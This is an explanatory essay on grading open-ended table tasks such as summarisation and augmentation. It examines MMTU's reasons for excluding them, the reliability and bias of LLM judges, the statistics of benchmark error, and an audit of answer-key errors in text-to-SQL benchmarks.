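# Evaluating tasks with no single correct answer: table summaries, table augmentation and LLM judges

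## Table summarisation, table augmentation and the case for leaving them out of benchmarks

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and writes text in response to a prompt. Researchers use benchmarks to compare these models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent an ability of interest. In GSM8K, one of its examples, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the stored one.

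That stored answer is the ground truth, the answer or label that a benchmark treats as correct for a question. It may be wrong, because people who write answer keys make mistakes. A ground truth makes grading easy. If a model has to find the largest city in a table of city populations, a short script can compare its reply with the stored name. This is objective evaluation, which means grading by a fixed rule, so that anyone who applies it to the same output gets the same score.

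*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "open-ended" for evaluations with many possible correct responses. The document is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI evaluators. Graders of open-ended tasks often replace the answer key with a reference, an LLM judge or both. A reference is one acceptable output, usually written by a person, with which the grader compares other outputs. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade another model's output, often with a rubric that spells out what each score requires.

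Exact matching is still far more common than LLM judges or human ratings. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of their scoring, while 17.1% used LLM judges and 13.0% used human ratings. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (Gomm, de Rijke and Hulsebos, 2026) compared 23 benchmarks for getting answers and insights out of tables. Exact matching was again the most common method, and five of the 23 used an LLM judge.

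### What the two tasks involve

In table summarisation, a model receives a table and writes a short text that reports what matters in it. Take a company's sales by region:

| Region | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| North | 120 | 150 |
| South | 200 | 190 |
| East | 80 | 120 |
| West | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 500 | 560 |

Here are three summaries that a model might write:

- S1: "Sales rose 12% to 560, and East grew fastest, by 50%."
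- S2: "South stayed the largest region, although its sales fell 5%."
- S3: "Sales rose 12% to 560, and South grew fastest, by 50%."

S1 and S2 are true. S3 is false, because South's sales fell from 200 to 190 and East was the region that grew by 50%. Anyone can check this against the table without a list of all the acceptable summaries. S3 fails on faithfulness, which requires an output to state only what its source table or document supports.

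Choosing between S1 and S2 is harder. A finance director probably wants S1, which gives the total, while the head of the South region probably wants S2. The two summaries differ in salience, which is how much a fact matters to the intended reader, and we can't tell from the table who that reader is.

Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Summarizing and Exploring Tabular Data in Conversational Search*, ran into this when they built a summarisation dataset for voice assistants, which can't sensibly read a whole table aloud. They wanted summaries that answer the user's question and also hint at what else the table contains, so that the user can ask more. For each of 200 Wikipedia tables, five crowd workers each wrote a summary of roughly 30 to 50 words. Seven judges then picked the best of the five, and the summary with the most votes became the "ground truth", though in the terms used above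 it was a reference, one good summary among several. No winner got more than five of the seven votes, and for 46 of the tables the winner got only two.

Their results also show that models do make errors like the one in S3. T5, an early model and the best they tested, got a quantity wrong in 84% of its summaries.

Table augmentation means adding rows, columns or cell values that belong in a table but are not in it. *EntiTables* (Zhang and Balog, 2017) describes an assistant for people working in spreadsheets. Once the user has typed a caption, some column headings and a few names down the left-hand side, the system offers ranked lists of further names (row population) and further headings (column population). It draws these suggestions from a knowledge base and a large collection of Wikipedia tables. LLMs can draw on what they learned in training instead. *Large Language Model-Enhanced Relational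 Operators* (2026), a benchmark, includes an operation that fills in missing cells, rows or columns from context or world knowledge, for example by inferring a "State" column from a "Location" column.

The instruction determines how much freedom a model has. For the sales table, a column showing the change from 2024 to 2025 must contain 30, −10, 40 and 0. A column of regional managers also has one right answer, but the model needs the company's records to find it. If the instruction is only to add a useful column, then market share, sales per head and a forecast for 2026 would all be acceptable. *TEXT2DB* (2025), a benchmark for updating databases from documents, limits this freedom. A human annotator wrote a clear instruction, found the relevant documents and edited the database by hand, and the edited values became the ground truth.

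### How MMTU chose its tasks

The case for leaving both tasks out comes from *MMTU* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2025), a large benchmark of table skills built by researchers at the University of Michigan and Microsoft. The version published at NeurIPS has 28,136 questions covering 25 tasks, drawn from 52 existing datasets. (Another version has 30,647.) Each question has an instruction, one or more tables and a ground-truth answer. The tasks include spotting erroneous cells, deciding whether two rows describe the same thing, and translating a question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases.

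To find candidates, Xing and colleagues surveyed two decades of research on data management, programming languages and web data. They then applied three selection rules:

1. The task must be one that real users face and that would otherwise take a human expert. This rules out internal database problems such as query optimisation.
2. The task must be objectively evaluable, with a unique ground truth that people have labelled by hand.
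3. The task must use real tables, which rules out synthetic or deliberately altered data.

Rule 2 excludes table summarisation and augmentation because, as Xing and colleagues write, such tasks "lack unique ground-truth and may require subjective fuzzy LLM-based evaluations".

A unique ground truth is better understood as one to which every correct output is equivalent under a stated rule. For SQL questions, MMTU's grading software runs the model's query, so two differently worded queries can both be right. For some other tasks, it ignores the order of items in a list. MMTU also doesn't exclude everything that resembles augmentation. One of its 25 tasks is data imputation, in which a model predicts a missing cell value and the grading software checks the prediction against the answer key.

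Under limitations, Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they omitted subjective or creative tasks "for ease of evaluation", and that these tasks "are also important to users". They name summarisation and enrichment (another word for augmentation) among the omissions, and suggest adding such tasks in future work. Their rules are therefore in some tension, since the first selects for what users need and the second then removes part of it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns more generally that evaluators who decide to automate grading come under pressure to measure whatever a machine can score easily, which may not be what they set out to measure.

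### The argument as four premises

Xing and colleagues spend one sentence on the exclusion and don't present it as a formal argument. The following is a reconstruction of the reasoning that would support it:

1. A benchmark needs objective evaluation.
2. Objective evaluation needs a unique labelled answer.
3. Summaries and additions to tables have no unique labelled answer.
4. What remains is grading by LLMs, which is subjective and fuzzy.

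If all four are true, summarisation and augmentation don't belong in a benchmark.

The demand for objectivity is common. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), for example, defines a benchmark dataset as curated questions and answers that yield an objective measure of performance. But not everyone who builds table benchmarks draws MMTU's conclusion. *Data Analysis in the Wild* (2026) includes open-ended insights and summaries, and uses an LLM to score them against references, after first checking that the LLM's scores agreed with human judgement.

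The link between objectivity and a unique answer seems to be the weakest part of the case for exclusion. MMTU's second rule mentions the two together, but they can be read as separate requirements, neither of which implies the other. S3 is a problem for the stronger reading, that objectivity requires a unique answer, because a fixed rule (compute each region's growth and compare it with the claim) rejects S3 without any unique correct summary. Gomm and colleagues describe a more general version of this, which they call programmatic validation. The benchmark's builders write small tests for each question, such as whether a value lies within acceptable bounds, and count any output that passes them as correct. Such tests are as repeatable as exact matching, but somebody has to write them for every question, and it's hard to see what test would decide between S1 and S2.

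It is very plausible that summaries have no single correct answer, given how Zhang and colleagues' judges split their votes. Whether augmentation has one depends on the instruction, as the sales table shows.

Xing and colleagues write only that these tasks "may require" LLM grading, not that it is the only option. The seven works they cite for the two tasks appeared between 2012 and 2020, whereas Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, trace the use of LLMs as judges to 2023. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, scored summaries with ROUGE and BLEU, which count the words and phrases an output shares with a reference. More recent work mixes methods. *FreshTab* (2025), a benchmark of short texts about tables, used crowd workers to highlight the individual words that were wrong or misleading, a model trained to check statements against tables, and an LLM judge.

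MMTU may have left these tasks out simply because they are harder to grade and a team already assembling 52 datasets had to stop somewhere. That is a good reason to leave a task out of one benchmark, but a much weaker reason to think that nobody can measure the task well.

### Three things "fuzzy" could mean

Xing and colleagues don't explain what they mean by "fuzzy". The word could refer to a vague criterion, to random variation or to systematic bias, and these call for different remedies.

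Suppose an LLM judge is asked whether S1 or S2 is the better summary of the sales table. The criterion is vague because "better" depends on the reader, and the instruction doesn't mention one. A human judge would have to guess at the reader too, so if this is the complaint, it is about the question and has little to do with LLMs. It would help to ask a more specific question, such as which summary is more useful to the head of the South region.

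Random variation is a different problem, in which the same judge gives the same summary a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next. It lowers reliability, the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured reliability for two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, over 29 questions. Differences between questions accounted for 55.3% of the variance in their scores, and noise within the same question accounted for the other 44.7%. A single score had a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 points either way. Averaging several runs reduces this margin. If the runs are independent, the margin is divided by the square root of their number, so the average of nine runs would have a margin of about 0.4 points.

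Systematic bias doesn't shrink in this way. A judge that favours whichever summary comes first will keep favouring it however many times the grader repeats the question. This is a failure of validity, the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. Norman and colleagues tested 21 LLM judges and found two that repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly, with a reliability above 0.95 out of 1, but clearly favoured answers in one position. For this reason *CyclicJudge* (2026) estimates bias and random noise separately. Swapping the order of the two summaries can expose a preference for position, and using a panel of different judges can dilute the biases of any one of them.

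Bias also poses a problem for the demand for objectivity, because a biased judge can meet it. A judge that always picks the first summary is perfectly objective by the definition above, since anyone who applies its rule to the same pair in the same order gets the same result. Yet it would choose S3 over S2 whenever S3 came first.

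## What a unique labelled answer gives a benchmark score

A comparison between models is worth little if two teams can grade the same output and get different scores, which is a good reason for a benchmark to need objective evaluation. Whether objective evaluation needs a unique labelled answer depends on what that answer contributes to a score and whether anything else could contribute the same thing.

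### What the stored answer does

A stored answer sets the grading rule before anyone has seen a model's output. If the stored answer is "South", "South" passes and "East" fails, however well the model argues for it.

A unique labelled answer also makes grading repeatable. In Xing and colleagues' MMTU software, one program saves a model's answers to a file and a separate script grades them. Anyone who runs the script on that file should get the same score. The model's answers are less consistent, because LLMs usually pick their words partly at random. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing evaluations, scores from two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. With a fixed answer key, all of the difference between runs comes from the model.

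The most valuable benefit is probably that other people can audit the answer key. MMTU's key has 28,136 answers, and anyone can check one against its table. A correction then applies to every model, since the saved responses only need regrading. An LLM judge produces a new verdict for every answer from every model. For the 26 models on the MMTU leaderboard, that would mean about 730,000 verdicts, and someone who checks the verdict on one model's answer learns little about the verdict on the next model's.

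Someone still has to audit the stored answers. Xing and colleagues had domain experts review 20 questions from each task. Finding no errors in 20 questions would give only limited reassurance, because a task with 14% of its stored answers wrong would still pass such a review about one time in twenty.

### How far chance could move the score

A benchmark's questions are a sample of all the questions that its builders could have asked, and a different sample would give a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this difference. If a model gets a proportion p of n questions right, and the questions are independent and count equally, then

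standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

GPT-5 leads the MMTU leaderboard with 0.696. (The leaderboard dates its scores to 20 October 2025, so it leaves out every model released since.) Its standard error is

√(0.696 × 0.304 / 28,136) ≈ 0.0027

The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times this, or about 0.0054 either way. So if the random choice of questions were the only source of error, we could be fairly confident that GPT-5's true score was between 0.691 and 0.701.

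Xing and colleagues print ±0.01 next to the models' scores and don't explain it. It may be this 95% margin rounded to two decimal places, but it could also be the spread over repeated runs or a cautious round number. Under the checklist in *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), authors should state which source of variation their error bars capture and how they calculated them, which Xing and colleagues don't do.

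The simple formula also makes two assumptions that don't quite hold for MMTU. The first is that every question counts equally. The category scores on the leaderboard show that the overall score is a plain average over the 25 tasks, whatever their size. In the larger version of MMTU, the task of matching rows that describe the same thing had 4,380 questions, while the task of working out a transformation from its output table had 87. A question in the second task therefore counted about 50 times as much as one in the first. A rough calculation with these weights gives a standard error of about 0.004.

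The other assumption is that the questions are independent. Several questions may use the same database, and a model that misunderstands one column can get all of them wrong. *evalci* cites 2024 work by Miller on a similar problem, in which a model answers the same question repeatedly and the correct standard error could be more than three times the naive one. If shared databases had an equally strong effect, which is a pessimistic guess, MMTU's 28,136 questions would carry about as much information as 3,100 independent ones.

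A common answer key also helps when two models have close scores. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.691, only 0.005 behind GPT-5. Since both models answered the same questions, we can ignore those that both got right or both got wrong. If exactly one model was right on a proportion d of the n questions, the standard error of the gap is about √(d / n). With d at 10%, the gap would be more than 2.5 standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence that GPT-5 is better on this benchmark. With d at 20%, it would be a borderline 1.9. The published averages don't include d, so we can't tell from them how strong the evidence is. Such uncertainty is common. When *evalci* re-analysed a public comparison of several models, a third of the gaps between neighbours on the leaderboard were not statistically significant.

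None of this arithmetic needs a unique answer. The formula for p needs only a pass or a fail on each question, which can come from an answer key, a test or a judge. For marks out of ten, a statistician would use the observed spread of the marks instead. The formula doesn't account for bias in the grading, but it doesn't account for errors in an answer key either.

### Many right answers under one rule

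Suppose a question about the sales table asks for two regions whose 2025 sales together exceed 250. North and South (340), North and East (270), South and East (310), and South and West (290) are all correct. These answers aren't equivalent, but a script can grade all of them by adding two numbers, and everyone who runs it gets the same result. So evaluation can be objective without a unique answer, but it needs a fixed test that correct outputs pass and incorrect ones fail.

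SQL is a more realistic case, although here something unique remains. Suppose the company's database stores the four regions without the "Total" row, and the question is which region sold most in 2025. These two queries both return South:

- `SELECT region FROM sales ORDER BY sales_2025 DESC LIMIT 1`
- `SELECT region FROM sales WHERE sales_2025 = (SELECT MAX(sales_2025) FROM sales)`

Different SQL queries can correctly answer the same question, so a grader that compared their text could fail a correct one. MMTU's grader runs the queries instead. SQL fits MMTU's selection rules because the correct result is unique.

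Grading by execution can still pass a wrong query if the data doesn't distinguish it from a correct one. For example, a model might write `sales_2024` instead of `sales_2025`. South was also the largest region in 2024, so the wrong query returns the right answer and passes. If we add a fifth region with sales of 210 in 2024 and 100 in 2025, the wrong query returns the new region and fails, while both correct queries still return South.

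### What counts as the same answer

Even a short factual answer needs a rule for which forms of it count as correct. One of MMTU's data imputation questions has a table with a person's name missing. The model identified the person but wrote "D. H. McFadden" where the stored answer was "David Henry McFadden", so it got no credit. Xing and colleagues classify this as a failure of table understanding, because the other names in the column appear in full.

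Marking the abbreviated name wrong is reasonable, because someone cleaning a spreadsheet wants a consistent column, and an abbreviation could cause trouble later, for example when a program tries to match it with a full name elsewhere. But the model did identify the right man, so its answer is correct if the rule is "same person" and wrong if the rule is "same person, in the format of the column". Either rule is objective once chosen, but the table doesn't determine which one to use. Users of a benchmark that applies the stricter rule should know that it measures attention to format as well as knowledge.

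A benchmark with unique answers may still use an LLM for grading. *TableVista* (Yang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) asks questions about pictures of tables and standardises every answer as a unique short phrase or number, with an average length of 1.4 words. Because exact matching could penalise small differences in formatting, GPT-5-mini checks whether each answer that fails to match means the same thing as the correct one. The judge never sees the answers that match, so it can't mark them wrong. But it can pass wrong answers that exact matching had failed, so an overly lenient judge would raise scores.

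### An audit of two text-to-SQL benchmarks

In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) checked the quality of text-to-SQL answer keys. Text-to-SQL seems well suited to answer keys because annotators can run their own queries and grading is automatic.

With two colleagues at the University of Illinois, they audited BIRD Mini-Dev, which has 498 distinct questions, and Spider 2.0-Snow, which has 547. The audit covers only 121 of the Spider questions, because the Spider team has not published reference queries for the rest. Of the six benchmarks they considered, BIRD had the most leaderboard entries and Spider 2.0-Snow had the longest reference queries.

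The audit had three stages:

1. A program built on OpenAI's o3 model examined each question. It wrote small queries to test the stored one, ran them on the database and produced a report.
2. Two members of the team independently checked every question that the program had flagged. All four discussed any disagreements.
3. The team looked for similar mistakes in other questions about the same databases. For BIRD, they also added errors that an earlier audit by the company Arcwise had found.

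They found errors in 263 of the 498 BIRD questions (52.8%) and 76 of the 121 Spider questions (62.8%). Many questions had more than one type of error, so the columns below add up to more than these totals.

| Type of error | Example | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't match the question | The question excludes the boundary values and the query includes them | 77 | 37 |
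| The query misreads the data | It finds the people who edited a post, not the person who wrote it | 152 | 44 |
| The annotator got a fact wrong | "K-12" supposedly means grades 1 to 12, but it includes kindergarten | 28 | 9 |
| The question is ambiguous | It asks for the doctor's diagnosis, and two tables have a diagnosis column | 78 | 18 |

These figures rely on checks by the people who wrote the paper, who counted a question as faulty if it had any one of the four problems. But they didn't accept all of the program's reports, confirming 228 of the 274 BIRD questions it flagged. The program missed 23 of the 161 errors that Arcwise had found, and no human systematically reviewed the questions it passed, so some errors probably remain uncounted.

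The Spider team had already tried to fix the wording in July 2025 by rewriting 71 of the 121 questions, but Jin and Zhu found that this only reduced the error rate from 66.1% to 62.8% and introduced new errors into six questions. In one rewritten question, the team asked for a percentage of motorcyclist deaths but gave a formula for deaths per collision, which could exceed 100%. The team updated its reference queries in October 2025, after the audit, so the current error rate may be lower.

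### How much of this is ambiguity

The ambiguous questions matter most here, because they lack a unique answer even though the benchmark stores one. Jin and Zhu call a question ambiguous if it has several reasonable readings that lead to different results, or if it doesn't make clear what the output should look like.

One BIRD question asks which driver had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix. The database holds many French Grands Prix, but the question doesn't specify a year or whether the answer should be the driver's name or ID number. The corrected version asks about every year of the race and requests the ID, so it has one right result. A benchmark builder can often remove such ambiguity by writing a longer question.

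Some of the Spider cases are closer to the McFadden problem. In seven questions, the stored query deletes quotation marks from the output. The questions never mention this, and the grader fails every model that leaves them in. The meaning of each question is clear enough, but the rule for which outputs count as equivalent is missing, and here the model can't infer it from a column of examples.

A few of the factual errors are also borderline. For several medical questions, BIRD supplies a formula that calculates a patient's age as the current year minus the year of birth. Jin and Zhu count this as an error, since age is the number of completed years. They are right about age, but a model that followed the formula answered correctly under the rule it was given.

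If we set aside every question with an ambiguity error, 185 faulty questions remain in BIRD Mini-Dev (37% of the BIRD questions) and 58 in Spider 2.0-Snow (48% of the Spider questions). These look like plain mistakes. Ambiguity explains a substantial part of the problem, but for most of the faulty questions, the annotators stored a wrong answer when a right one existed.

### What the errors did to the rankings

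Jin and Zhu then checked a random sample of 100 of the 1,534 questions in BIRD's full development set. They made corrections for 48, changing the stored query in 41, the wording of the question in 19 and the background knowledge supplied with it in 17. In six cases they changed the database because a wrong query was returning the right result, as in the sales example above. For the French Grand Prix question, they added a lap of just over 11 minutes. A query that sorts lap times as text puts 11 minutes before 2 minutes, so the new lap exposes the mistake.

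They re-ran 16 text-to-SQL agents on both versions, using every open-source agent on the BIRD leaderboard that they could reproduce. These agents are programs that use language models to write and often revise queries. The table shows the scores of six agents as percentages.

| Agent | Original score | Original rank | Corrected score | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 73 | 1 | 71 | 7 |
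| OpenSearch-SQL | 71 | 2 | 69 | 11 |
| GSR | 66 | 4 | 68 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 64 | 6 | 81 | 1 (tied) |
| CHESS | 62 | 7 | 81 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 58 | 14 | 75 | 5 |

Twelve agents gained and four lost. Agents moved five places on average, and the largest moves were nine places, both up and down. On the corrected questions, the leader of the original ranking scored ten points below the best agent.

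Rank correlation summarises these changes in one number, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The ranking on the 100 original questions had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, so the sample was reasonably representative. That same ranking had a correlation of only 0.32 with the ranking on the corrected questions. The wording of the questions mattered as well as the queries. When the team repaired the queries by hand but left the questions unchanged, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.59 with the fully corrected one.

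The 0.32 is imprecise because it comes from only 16 agents, and a rough 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.7. Ten of the agents also started within six points of each other, so a handful of questions could move one of them several places in the ranking. Any single score on 100 questions has a margin of error of nine or ten points, but both versions use the same 100 questions, so sampling luck can't explain the differences between them. On average, the corrections changed the verdict on 24 of each agent's 100 answers. CHESS came first in all four corrected versions that the team tried.

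### Fixed errors and random errors

BIRD's original scores were reliable, in that anyone who ran the grading script on the same queries would have got the same numbers. But the scores were much less valid as a measure of which systems write correct SQL.

A wrong answer key does damage because it affects models' scores differently. In five of the questions where CHESS gained credit after the annotator's query was corrected, the annotator had left out `DISTINCT`, the keyword that stops a count from including the same item twice. CHESS's answers were right but had been marked wrong. On two of those questions, another agent, SFT CodeS-15B, had made the same mistake as the annotator and received credit.

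We can write this as a formula. Suppose a proportion e of the stored answers are wrong. A model matches the good ones at a rate a and the bad ones at a rate b. Its expected score is

(1 − e) × a + e × b

If half the answer key is wrong, a model that matches the key on 90% of the correctly labelled questions (a = 0.9) and 30% of the mislabelled ones (b = 0.3) scores 0.60. A weaker model with a = 0.8 and b = 0.5 scores 0.65, because it repeats more of the annotators' mistakes. Adding more questions of the same quality would only make us more confident in the wrong ranking.

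Suppose instead that a grader has a perfect key but reverses its verdict on a random 10% of answers, whichever model wrote them. A model with a true score of p would then get an expected score of 0.1 + 0.8p. GPT-5's score on MMTU would fall from 0.696 to 0.657, and that of OpenAI's smaller o4-mini from 0.660 to 0.628. The gap would shrink from 0.036 to 0.029, but with 28,136 questions it would still be far larger than chance would explain, and the models would stay in the right order.

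A benchmark doesn't strictly need objective evaluation to rank models correctly. The most important requirement is that grading errors don't favour some models over others. If they don't, even a somewhat random grader can rank models correctly given enough questions. A perfectly repeatable grader whose errors do favour some models can rank them wrongly however many questions it has. Whether LLM judges meet this requirement has to be tested, and they often don't. A unique labelled answer doesn't guarantee it either.

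### MMTU's quality filter

MMTU takes its SQL questions from five datasets, including BIRD, so it may contain some of these errors. Xing and colleagues did filter their questions for quality before the official release in October 2025. That release has 28,136 questions, about 8% fewer than the 30,647 in the earlier version.

Most scores rose by between 0.015 and 0.02. OpenAI's o3 went from 0.671 to 0.691 and GPT-4o from 0.491 to 0.507, although DeepSeek-R1's score barely changed. Rerunning the models may explain part of the rise. Still, a rise of 0.02 is nearly four times the 95% margin of 0.0054 calculated above, so choosing which questions to keep may have changed the scores more than random sampling of questions was likely to.

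The number of bad questions is less clear. In a separate analysis, Xing and colleagues asked o4-mini to classify the roughly 11,000 questions it had answered incorrectly. It attributed its errors on 3.2% of them, about 350 questions, to ambiguous or poor ground truth, whereas the filter removed about 2,500 questions. These numbers needn't agree, because the two exercises had different purposes and the filter could also remove questions that o4-mini had answered correctly. But the size of the gap suggests that the count of bad questions depends a good deal on how they are identified.

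An LLM played a small part in choosing the questions, as Xing and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to remove any that might raise privacy or security concerns. This filtering affects which questions count towards the score, but not whether an answer is right.

### The tasks the score leaves out

MMTU's published ±0.01 covers only the tasks it includes, so it doesn't reflect the effect of leaving out summarisation and augmentation. If Xing and colleagues had found a way to score these and had added them as two more tasks with the same weight as the other 25, GPT-5's overall score would be between 0.644, if it failed both completely, and 0.719, if it did both perfectly. Neither extreme is likely, but the lower figure is 0.052 below the published score, nearly ten times the 95% margin.

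The MMTU leaderboard gives some reason for caution about guessing the missing scores from the others. Grok-3-mini scores 0.051 below GPT-5 overall but higher on finding relationships between columns (0.679 against 0.648) and slightly higher on joining tables. Mistral-Large scores 0.830 on matching rows and columns across tables but only 0.048 on finding a particular cell in a large table. If results vary this much among tasks with answer keys, they may well vary as much between those tasks and summarisation.

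MMTU scores are probably somewhat related to summary quality. A model that can't find the right cell will also get numbers wrong in its summaries, so a high score is weak evidence of faithfulness. It is hardly any evidence of salience, because none of the 25 tasks requires a model to decide which facts in a table a finance director needs to know, and adding more SQL questions wouldn't change that.

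## Why one table has many correct summaries

The third premise in the case for exclusion is that summaries and additions to tables have no unique labelled answer. This seems clearly right for summaries, even for a table as small as the sales table. The reasons matter because some are much easier to handle in a benchmark than others.

### Counting the true statements

The sales table supports at least 19 simple true statements:

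- eight sales figures, one for each region in each year
- four changes, one for each region
- two totals
- one change in the total
- four extremes (the largest and the smallest region in each year)

If a summary makes two of these statements, there are 171 possible pairs (19 × 18 / 2). If it makes three, there are 969 possible triples. Many would be poor summaries. In five of the triples, one statement follows from the other two by arithmetic, as with totals of 500 and 560 and a rise of 60. Others are dull, such as West's 2024 sales paired with North's 2025 sales. But they are all true, so a grader can't reject any of them for being wrong.

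The count is also too low because it leaves out percentages. S1 (total sales up 12%, East growing fastest) and S2 (South still the largest region, but down 5%) both use percentages, so neither is among the 171 pairs. Adding the percentage change for each region and for the total gives 24 statements, 276 pairs and 2,024 triples.

### Where the variety comes from

The writer first has to choose which facts to include. In *Table-to-Text*, Bao, Tang and colleagues (2018) asked annotators to describe a single row of a Wikipedia table in one sentence, using at least two cells but not necessarily all of them. Their tables had about four columns on average, and there are 11 ways to choose two or more cells from a row of four. In their example, the sentence names the team that won the Singapore Cup in 1997 and omits the runner-up. A sentence with both teams would have been just as correct, but the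 dataset has only one reference for each row.

Writers also aggregate the figures in different ways. South's change from 200 to 190 can be reported as a fall of 10, a fall of 5%, or a drop in its share of total sales from 40% to 34%. A writer could instead group the regions and report that North and East gained 70 between them while South and West lost 10. Candan, Cao and colleagues argue in *AlphaSum* that table summarisation can benefit from knowing which ways of clustering values are acceptable, which can't be determined from the figures alone.

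The same fact can also be worded in different ways, such as "East's sales rose from 80 to 120" and "East sold 120, up from 80". The intended reader affects all of these choices. Zhang and colleagues asked their crowd workers to imagine a friend on the phone and to "describe several rows or columns that you find interesting", which left much of the choice to each writer's taste.

A benchmark can remove differences in wording by counting two summaries as the same if each follows from the other. The two sentences about East count as the same under this rule. Equivalent summaries may still differ in tone, since "fell only 5%" and "slumped 5%" leave different impressions. The rule doesn't remove differences in aggregation. A rise from 80 to 120 implies a rise of 40, but a rise of 40 could also be from 100 to 140, so the two statements aren't equivalent. S1 and S2 also remain different, because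 neither follows from the other.

If we loosened the rule by letting the grader use the table to work out what follows, S1 would be equivalent to "West sold 100 in 2024", because every true statement about the table follows from the table. Formally, there would be a unique answer, but the benchmark would only test whether summaries are true.

### How the reader changes the ranking

Suppose an investor and the manager of the South region each give points to the facts in S1 and S2 for how useful each fact is to them. The points here are invented.

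| Fact | Summary | Investor | Manager of South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total sales rose 12% to 560 | S1 | 5 | 2 |
| East grew fastest, by 50% | S1 | 3 | 1 |
| South stayed the largest region | S2 | 2 | 3 |
| South's sales fell 5% | S2 | 2 | 5 |

For the investor, S1 scores 8 points to S2's 4, and for the manager, S2 scores 8 to S1's 3. Once the points are written down, anyone who adds them up gets the same ranking, so salience can be graded objectively for a stated purpose. The hard part is assigning the points, because even "an investor" is a vague description. An investor who worries that the company depends too much on one region might prefer S2.

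People who are given no purpose for a summary choose very different facts. Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, had five people summarise each of 100 news articles and mark the sentences they had based their summaries on. Of the 16.6 sentences in an average article, at least three of the five people agreed on only 0.63, and all five agreed on about three sentences across all 100 articles. News articles repeat facts, so two people who marked different sentences may have had the same fact in mind, but it would take a lot of repetition to explain numbers this low.

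### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Xing and colleagues describe the tasks they left out of MMTU as "subjective or creative". In *ToTTo*, a dataset of one-sentence table descriptions, Parikh, Wang and colleagues (2020) write that summarisation is "much more subjective, which can make the task underconstrained and difficult to evaluate". Both accounts conflate several properties that a task can have separately.

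A question can have many correct answers and be perfectly clear, like the earlier one about two regions whose 2025 sales together exceed 250.

A question is underspecified if it leaves out something the answer depends on. "Which region did best in 2025?" is underspecified because South sold the most but East grew the most. Each reading has one definite answer, so specifying whether "best" means sales or growth would fix the question.

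Extra detail doesn't settle subjective questions. Two people with the same job and needs can disagree about whether S1 is more pleasant to read than S2 without either being wrong.

Other claims are impossible to check with the available evidence. For example, East may have grown because a competitor closed its shops there. This is true or false regardless of taste, but the table has no information about competitors.

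"Summarise this table" has many correct answers, and it is underspecified unless the instruction describes the reader. The task is also partly subjective, mostly in style, but a grader can still check a summary against the table. Having many correct answers and a vague instruction are the easier problems, because a benchmark builder can write a test that accepts several answers or add the missing information to the instruction. So the lack of a unique answer, the reason Xing and colleagues give, is probably not the main obstacle to grading summaries.

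### Faithfulness and salience

In *LLM-based NLG Evaluation*, a survey of how LLMs grade generated text, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) note that a good news summary has to capture the key information, stay faithful to its source and read fluently. Some of these qualities can be graded more objectively than others.

Faithfulness to a table is largely objective; S3, for example, is false whoever reads it. But a faithful summary may not answer the reader's question. One summary that Zhang and colleagues examined named Mont Blanc as the highest mountain in France, at 4,810 metres. The question was about prominence (roughly, how far a peak rises above its surroundings), but the model had used the elevation column.

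People can disagree about whether a table supports a summary. "East drove the growth" is reasonable, since East contributed 40 of the increase of 60, but someone could object that the table doesn't show what caused the growth. Parikh and colleagues found that annotators removing unsupported phrases from sentences for ToTTo often disagreed about verbs. Raters also judged only 93.6% of the finished, human-written sentences to be faithful.

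Agreement can be much lower for ordinary text. In *Constrained Abstractive Summarization* (2020), three annotators compared pairs of summaries, and their agreement was 0.45 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This is some evidence against treating faithfulness as objective, but the annotators had to combine factual errors, extra information and smoothness in a single verdict, so we can't tell how much they disagreed about the facts. For ToTTo, three annotators had the narrower task of marking the table cells that supported a sentence, and their kappa was 0.856.

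Salience is harder to agree on. In *The Sum of All Summaries*, Ai, Thronson and colleagues (2026) split documents into short units, roughly clauses, and asked GPT-5.6-terra and Claude Sonnet 5 to list the most important ones. The overlap between the two lists, measured by F1 (0 if they share nothing, 1 if they are identical), was only 0.464. F1 rose to 0.716 when the models instead picked the units that contributed to a given summary.

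Ai and colleagues take this as evidence that direct questions about salience are more subjective. That may be partly right, but a rough calculation from their reported precision and recall suggests that Claude listed about 2.6 times as many clauses as GPT. At that ratio, F1 couldn't have been higher than about 0.56 even if Claude had listed every clause GPT chose. Much of the disagreement was therefore probably about how many clauses to list, which the task left underspecified. Adding one worked example to the prompt raised F1 to 0.638.

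Their solution is to collect five summaries of each document and score a clause's salience from 0 to 5 by counting how many summaries include it. This avoids treating any one summary as correct, and it works well for a general audience. But for the sales table, the fall in South's sales might appear in only one of the five summaries and score 1, even though it is the most important fact for South's manager.

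Agreement among models can't safely replace a reader's judgement of what is important. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) inferred the priorities of 13 models from what they kept in summaries of different lengths. The priorities were generally consistent across model families but correlated only weakly with human judgements of importance.

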